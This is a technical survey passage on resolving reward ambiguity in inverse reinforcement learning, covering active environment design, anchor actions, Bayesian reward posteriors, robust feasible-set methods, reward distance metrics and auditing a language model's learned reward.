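A strictly optimal demonstrator shows which action is best but not by how much, so two environments are rarely enough to identify the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts, and assume that the reward depends only on the state.

Their first method lets the observer set any dynamics. It begins by finding the best and worst states through a knockout tournament. In each round, it pairs the remaining states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other state in its pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Since the policy covers every state, one environment is enough to compare all the pairs in a round.

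The method then makes the best and worst states ones the agent cannot leave, and offers it a gamble in every other state. The agent can stay where it is forever, or go to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. Rewards are scaled so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. If a state's reward is 0.3, the agent takes the gamble at p = 0.5 and refuses it at p = 0.25, which shows that the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further round halves the interval for every state at once. For 1,024 states, ten rounds find the best state, ten find the worst, and seven more locate every reward to within 1/128 of the full range. The number of environments grows with log(n/ε) for n states and an error of ε.

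This recovers any non-constant reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which is the most that can be learned from optimal behaviour in any set of environments. The method does not allow for mistakes by the agent. If the agent in the example refused the first gamble by accident, the search would continue between 0.5 and 1 and never reach 0.3.

Few observers can choose arbitrary dynamics, so Amin and Singh's second method selects from a given list of environments. Each observed policy rules out some rewards through Ng and Russell's linear constraints. At each step, the method picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of remaining rewards in the worst case. Amin and Singh prove that this greedy method rules out nearly the same volume as the best strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more environments.

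They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which the observer could only add or remove walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Adding or removing walls changes the distances to two rewards, which can reveal their relative size. The discount factor was 0.8, so an agent that settles in a cell four steps away instead of one eleven steps away must value the nearer cell at more than 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times the farther one.

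The table gives the largest error in any cell's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations in which the observer saw complete policies.

| How the observer chose the mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, best result from many mazes and settings | more than 5 |
| 25 mazes, best random method | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, greedy | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, greedy | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement comes from using several mazes, since even randomly chosen ones reduce the error from over 5 to about 1. Choosing them greedily matters for distinguishing a reward of 1 from a reward of 0.

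### Knowing the reward of one action

Economists usually have only one environment. To predict the effects of new policies, which Rawat and Rust describe as economists' main aim, they resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine.

The formula for compatible rewards shows why this is enough. Write g(s) for the known reward of the anchor action in state s. Putting the anchor action into the formula and rearranging gives

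v(s) = g(s) − log π(anchor|s) + γE[v(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. This is the ordinary equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with g(s) − log π(anchor|s) as the reward. It has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Once we have v, the formula gives the reward of every other action. The anchor supplies exactly the one number per state that the policy leaves free.

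The table applies this to the 62 per cent policy in the two-state world, with staying as the anchor and a discount factor of 0.5. It shows the result for three assumptions about the reward for staying, with A first in each pair of numbers.

| Assumed reward for staying | Values v(A), v(B) | Recovered reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (correct) | 1.95, 2.95 | 0, 1 |
| 5, 6 | 11.95, 12.95 | 5, 6 |
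| 0, 0 | 1.95, 0.95 | 1, −1 |

The last row is the shaped reward that leads the agent to A after the swap. Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. The choice of anchor values doesn't affect the fit here, since all three rows fit the demonstrations perfectly, but it does affect what the recovered reward predicts elsewhere.

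If the anchor values are wrong, the recovered reward differs from the true one by exactly a potential-shaping term, whose potential is the discounted sum of the errors an agent would accumulate by always taking the anchor action. When the error is the same in every state, this term is only a constant, as in the middle row. When the error varies between states, the shaping still doesn't affect predictions for the original dynamics and discount factor, even if we add a toll of known size to some action, because it cancels as before. However, it can make predictions wrong for a road closure or any other change in the dynamics.

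An anchor is credible when we can measure its reward separately, or at least have good reason to think that its reward is the same in every state. Engine replacement is a good candidate because the new engine costs the same however worn the old one is. If the old engine's scrap value falls with mileage, the assumption is slightly wrong, and the error is harmful because it varies with the state. Doing nothing is often a poor anchor, since a robot that stands still in mud may be worse off than one that stands still on dry ground.

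### Anchors with neural networks

GenPQR and DeepPQR, the two methods compared earlier, combine this idea with neural networks. They first estimate the policy and then solve for the values. A 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues, which Kang derives in his lecture note, instead trains a network for the Q-function on two objectives together. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded actions determines the differences between the Q-values in each state. Minimizing the error in the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action, whose reward is known, determines their level. The reward of any other action is then Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

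The squared Bellman error is too large by the variance of the next state's value when it is estimated from single next states, as in the earlier example of a risky action that leads to a state worth 0 or 10. The method corrects this by training a second function to predict that value from the current state and action. The second function's squared error estimates the variance, so subtracting it removes the bias. In the example, the best prediction is 5 and its squared error is 25. Subtracting this from the estimated squared Bellman error, also 25, gives the correct answer of 0. The second function is trained to minimise an error that the first function's objective subtracts, so training is a min-max problem, which the program solves by alternating gradient steps.

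This avoids estimating the transition probabilities, but the anchor action must still appear often enough in the data. If bus companies almost never replace an engine below 50,000 miles, the recovered rewards for low mileages depend on how the network extrapolates a very small probability.

### Transfer without full identification

If we only want to predict behaviour in one new environment, we may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this. Two observed environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits the two known policies also gives the soft-optimal policy in the third. Watching a demonstrator in the third environment would then tell us nothing new about the reward. This condition holds if and only if adding the third environment's equations to the matrix raises its rank by exactly n, the number of new unknown values.

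For example, observing behaviour at two discount factors in the same environment is enough to predict behaviour at any other discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. An action that always leaves the agent where it is meets this condition. Suppose a robot works in one of two separate yards and can stay put anywhere. Its behaviour can't reveal which yard it would prefer, because it can't move between them. That preference doesn't affect what it does at any discount factor, though it could if someone built a gate between the yards.

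Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid where wind also pushes the agent. The state includes the wind's direction, which the agent can't influence, so no number of demonstrators can identify the reward. Once they had demonstrators in four environments with different winds, adding more provided no further information. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it gave the right policy under new wind conditions. They suspect that the number four is related to the number of wind directions.

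Rolland and colleagues' other example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so the rank test requires a rank of 799. Two environments with different amounts of variation reached only 552, so the reward was not identifiable, yet the pair generalised to an environment with 15 times as much variation as the more variable of the two. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments determined all three weights exactly. Both experiments assume, as the theory does, that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy, so they don't show how many demonstrations a real application would need.

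## Working with many compatible rewards

Without a second environment or an anchor action, we cannot always narrow the compatible rewards down to one. We can keep them all and account for how much they differ when making decisions.

### Posterior distributions over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that reward. The likelihood usually assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Each recorded choice contributes its own factor to the likelihood, so the demonstrations can be partial or even isolated state-action pairs, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

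In the two-state world, give the rewards of A and B independent Gaussian priors with mean 0. The true rewards are still 0 and 1, and the demonstrations carry information only about the difference r(B) − r(A), not about the sum. These are the approximate posterior means and standard deviations:

| Prior standard deviation | Recorded choices | r(B) − r(A) | r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.92 ± 0.40 | 0.46 ± 0.73 |
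| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.07 |

The posterior for r(B) is ten times narrower in the last row than in the row above it, although the data are the same. All of the extra certainty comes from the narrow prior, and the true value of 1 is more than seven standard deviations away. Comparing the posterior's width with the prior's shows what the demonstrations contributed. In both rows, they only reduced the standard deviation of r(B) by a little under 30 per cent.

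If a program needs a single reward, it can use the posterior mean. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), Ramachandran and Amir showed that optimising for the mean minimises the expected policy loss. But *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a later objection that the best policy for the mean reward may contradict the demonstrations. Suppose a careless demonstrator chose X over Y, and the posterior gives probability 0.9 to rewards under which X is better by 1 and 0.1 to rewards under which Y is better by 20. The mean then favours Y by 1.1, so choosing Y minimises the expected loss but contradicts the demonstration. The program can instead use the most probable reward, which GPIRL returns.

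### The cost of sampling

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with a random walk. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes small changes to the reward and accepts or rejects each one, as Choi and Kim's sampler does. PolicyWalk has to solve the MDP for every proposal, sometimes thousands of times.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and works out the reward from them:

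R = (I − γP)Q

Here P gives the probability of reaching each next state and taking the best action there. One matrix multiplication replaces a full solution of the MDP. The prior is on rewards, so ValueWalk multiplies it by the determinant of I − γP to convert it into a prior on Q-values. ValueWalk can also calculate gradients with little computation, and it uses them to propose samples that are far apart but still plausible.

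Successive samples resemble one another, so the fair measure of cost is the time needed for the equivalent of one independent sample. These are the times in seconds on three grids:

| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 independent samples on the largest grid take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

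On the smallest grid, the demonstrator heads for a corner that has a reward of 10 and ends the trip. Some sampled reward functions give that corner a mildly negative reward, but only when they also give negative rewards elsewhere. The demonstrator might therefore be going to the corner to escape those other negative rewards, a possibility that a method returning only one reward function would have missed.

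### Posteriors with neural networks

ValueWalk can also sample the parameters of a function that approximates Q, but this took 2 to 19 hours on three simple control tasks. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, took one to five minutes. It uses variational inference, so it fits a distribution of a chosen shape instead of drawing samples. One network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, a second learns a Q-function, and a penalty with weight λ keeps the rewards and the Q-function roughly consistent with Bellman's equation.

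However, AVRIL learns only one Q-function, which ties the rewards to a single policy. On the nine-state grid, its posterior was much too narrow and gave almost no probability to the true rewards of the goal and a dangerous cell.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) model uncertainty in the Q-values instead. In their method, QVIRL, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a set of learned features for each state-action pair. A kernel on those features gives the correlations, so the Q-values form a Gaussian process. The method approximates the maximum over actions by a Gaussian, then uses Bellman's equation to obtain the distribution of the rewards. Training increases the likelihood while penalising distance from the prior.

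On 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five demonstrations of five steps, QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time. AVRIL's contained it 52 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had tuned λ in its favour. Coverage alone can mislead, because a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also reach 90 per cent if the prior matched the distribution that generated the rewards. The better evidence is that QVIRL's posterior was at a distance of 0.49 from ValueWalk's samples, compared with 1.70 for AVRIL's. Developers of competing methods ran both tests of AVRIL.

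QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn, which gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. These scores are evidence of good imitation but not of accurate uncertainty estimates, which can't be checked against the true posterior because no one can sample it for these games.

Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a different method to avoid solving the MDP. It trains a network to produce features, freezes it, and samples only the weights of a final linear layer, using people's preferences between demonstrations as data. Sampling then takes little compute, but the posterior does not include uncertainty about the features.

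### Cautious policies and better questions

A GP can predict a mean reward of 0 for an unfamiliar cell, making it look better than familiar cells with a reward of −1. A cautious planner subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the familiar cells and 1 for the unfamiliar one, this gives −1.2 and −2, so the planner stays in the familiar cells.

Scoring cells separately ignores the correlations between their rewards. QVIRL's developers therefore also chose the policy with the highest average return over the worst 10 per cent of rewards in the posterior. In this table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy. The worst cases in every row come from ValueWalk's posterior.

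| Posterior and policy | True return | Return in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, best on average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, best on average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, best on average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |

Caution made little difference with the two good posteriors. The gains in the worst cases were no larger than the standard errors, and QVIRL lost some true return. Caution helped AVRIL a great deal, but the result was still poor. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 in the worst 10 per cent, because it crosses cells about which the demonstrations give almost no information.

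Uncertainty can also guide requests for new demonstrations. Arora and Doshi describe an early method that requests demonstrations in states where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain under the posterior. The method in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead chooses requests to reduce the risk that the learned policy loses a lot of reward. With QVIRL's posterior, this criterion clearly outperformed random requests in a simulated lunar landing. In the grids, a criterion based on information about the reward worked almost as well with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL, progress stalled after ten requests.

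Requesting demonstrations where the reward's variance is highest can be futile. In the two-state world, the standard deviation of r(B) stays at 0.71 however many demonstrations we request, because no behaviour reveals the reward's additive constant. With a criterion based on actions or on lost reward, we stop requesting demonstrations once the remaining uncertainty affects neither.

People can also compare pairs of trajectories. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues fitted a GP reward to such comparisons and chose each new pair by how much information they expected the answer to give. In the human-in-the-loop study described with the other GP rewards, choosing the questions well more than halved the number needed, though a simulated person answered them.

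Bayesian optimisation uses a GP for a different purpose, to decide which rewards to test. Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed one such method, BO-IRL, in 2020. Its GP takes a reward's parameters and predicts how badly that reward fits the demonstrations. Each test requires solving the MDP, so BO-IRL next tries parameters where the predicted fit is good or the prediction is very uncertain. Its kernel first maps rewards that differ only by shaping to the same point, so one test covers them all. With an ordinary kernel, the search would treat two shaped versions of a reward as unrelated and test both. BO-IRL can find several separate regions of good rewards.

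### Choosing for the worst compatible reward

Computing a posterior requires a prior, and we may have no good reason to choose one prior over another. A feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies the constraints from the data, without assigning probabilities to them. Suppose an optimal demonstrator in the two-state world goes to B and stays there, and we know that each state's reward lies between 0 and 1. The feasible set is then every pair of rewards in that range with r(B) ≥ r(A). The difference r(B) − r(A) can be anything from 0 to 1, so an estimate of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.5, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by 1.

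Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general rule:

choose x to minimise the largest value of L(r, x) over all feasible rewards r

The loss L depends on what x will be used for. If x is a policy for a new environment, L(r, x) is the return that x would lose there if r were the true reward. The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how badly the data suit the task, whereas the test by Skalse and colleagues, described earlier, gives only a yes or no, however small the difference in results. When the goal is to output a reward, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. For example, if only rewards of 0 and 1 fit the data, 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error.

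Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another by the demonstrator's standards. It accepts demonstrations with a known limit on how far they fall short of optimal, and comparisons between trajectories or policies. It solves two convex problems to find the smallest and largest differences in return that any feasible reward allows. It uses the midpoint as its estimate, so the worst-case error is half the range.

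In their example, a simulated person named Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. One policy always steers right, the other always steers left, and Alice's true preference for the first over the second is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible values for this preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Because the range includes zero, the feedback was not enough to tell which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL estimated 0.20, the midpoint of the range, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

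With enough data, Rob-ReL's true error exceeds the best possible worst-case error by at most ε, with high probability. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². The proof assumes that some reward strictly satisfies every constraint, so it does not cover demonstrations declared to be exactly optimal. All rewards must also lie between 0 and 1. This limit partly serves as a prior, because without it potential shaping could make the worst case arbitrarily bad in a new environment.

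### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds a feasible set of rewards from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. The method takes a declared bound ε for each demonstrator, and a reward is feasible for that demonstrator if their return under it is within ε of the best achievable. The joint set contains the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

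Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the joint set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's ε is less than the share of time they spend on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20 per cent of the time on new pairs, the threshold for ε is 0.002.

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the true optimal policy is nearly optimal for every reward in the set. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a small average ε. The second allows every demonstrator to be poor, as long as each misleading reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound. This requires tight bounds and wide coverage. Both guarantees assume that the true reward satisfies the bounds.

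A constant reward always satisfies the bounds, so Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a clearly worse policy, such as acting at random.

The test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. The score is how far the best policy for the true reward falls short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
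|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last: feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last: maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal: feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal: maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the more informative test, because the twentieth demonstrator in the first series is optimal. Nineteen of the twenty demonstrators walk past any given portal, and maximum entropy IRL interprets this as a preference for walking. The feasible-set method allows for the possibility that each demonstrator doesn't know about most of the portals. But it also used the comparison policy, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that policy from the benefit of the set itself.

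In a second test, five demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score their answers. With all five demonstrators, it ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

In practice, the bounds are hard to choose. A bound that is too small can exclude the true reward, and one that is too large rules out almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring validation results, but this gives up the guarantees.

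### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To find out whether two training runs learned the same thing, we need a distance that ignores harmless differences. Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC in 2020. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each transition's reward with

r(s,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, with all actions and next states weighted equally, and M is the average of m over all states. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, so differences in scale and added constants have no effect. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

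The table applies this to three rewards in the two-state world, with γ = 0.5. The third gives 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else.

| Transition | True | Shaped | Staying in B | True and shaped, adjusted | Staying in B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B to A | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.625 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

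Under the true reward, for instance, the adjusted value of moving from A to B is 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After this adjustment, the true and shaped rewards are identical, so their distance is 0. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.83, which gives a distance of √(0.17/2) = 0.29. The third reward has the same best policy as the true one, but it makes leaving B a more serious mistake relative to staying in A.

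EPIC's averages include transitions that can't happen. A network that takes a state, an action and a next state as inputs also outputs a reward for "stay in A and arrive in B". Suppose it outputs 5 for that transition and the true reward for all others. This raises m(A) from 0 to 1.25. Even if we calculate the correlation only over possible transitions, the distance from the true reward is 0.74, although no agent could receive the reward of 5.

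DARD, a distance introduced by Wulfe and colleagues in 2022, averages over next states that the dynamics allow. One of its terms still pairs states reachable from the two ends of the transition, even if the dynamics don't allow a move from one to the other. In a world as small as this one, that term would again include the impossible transition, but in a large one it would at least pair only states near each other.

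STARC, a family of distances that Skalse, Gleave and others proposed in 2023, uses the dynamics throughout. One version picks a fixed policy, such as acting at random, computes its value function V under the reward, and replaces the reward with

E[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

This removes both shaping and redistribution among next states. STARC then divides each resulting reward by its length and measures the distance between the two. Impossible transitions don't affect this distance, so the network in the example is at distance 0 from the true reward. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is true. Skalse and Abate's scale from 0 to 1, used earlier for wrong models of the demonstrator, is a distance of this kind.

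The distance between two rewards depends on the environment. For example, the shaped reward recorded by action sent the agent to A after the actions swapped effects. In the training environment, before the swap, its adjusted values equal the true reward's, so the distance is 0 and doesn't reveal this failure. After the swap, the true reward's adjusted values are 0.25 for either action that leads to B and −0.25 for the others, while the shaped reward's are −0.75 and 0.75. Dividing each set of values by its length makes them exact opposites, so the distance is 1.

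### Auditing what a language model was trained to pursue

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a posterior over rewards to examine a language model's training. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original.

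The whole continuation counts as a single action, so there is no next state and potential shaping can't arise. The reward is a weighted sum of features from the language model's frozen representations. The weights have a Gaussian prior, and the probability that the trained model's text is the better of a pair depends on the difference between the two texts' rewards. Variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

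The final reward ranked 75 per cent of pairs correctly for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a second test on helpfulness, both models reached about 73 per cent.

Bou and colleagues' main evidence that the ambiguity shrank is that the logarithm of the posterior's volume fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76 and 75 per cent. The smaller model has 2,048 features, so if the change is spread evenly over them, each weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16 per cent.

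It is also unclear how much of the contraction reflects knowledge of the reward. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If the single round used all the pairs, the difference must come from the approximation. If it used only a fifth of them, the other four fifths would narrow the posterior anyway. Treating the weights as independent also understates the uncertainty. In the two-state world, the same approximation would give r(B) as 0.50 ± 0.04 after 10,000 choices, when the correct standard deviation is 0.71.

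Retraining gives stronger evidence that the recovered reward is useful. Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the posterior mean of the reward. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. Accuracy on pairs would not have predicted this difference. The researchers could make this comparison because they had chosen the training reward themselves. An auditor of someone else's model would not have the true reward to compare against, and would also need a copy of the model from before training.

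They also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the resulting texts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58, the mean reward about 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the reward 0.86 to 0.88. The variance also correlated at 0.99 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a linear reward grows with the squares of the features. The variance is therefore a good warning that a text is unusual, but a detector that used only the features might work as well.
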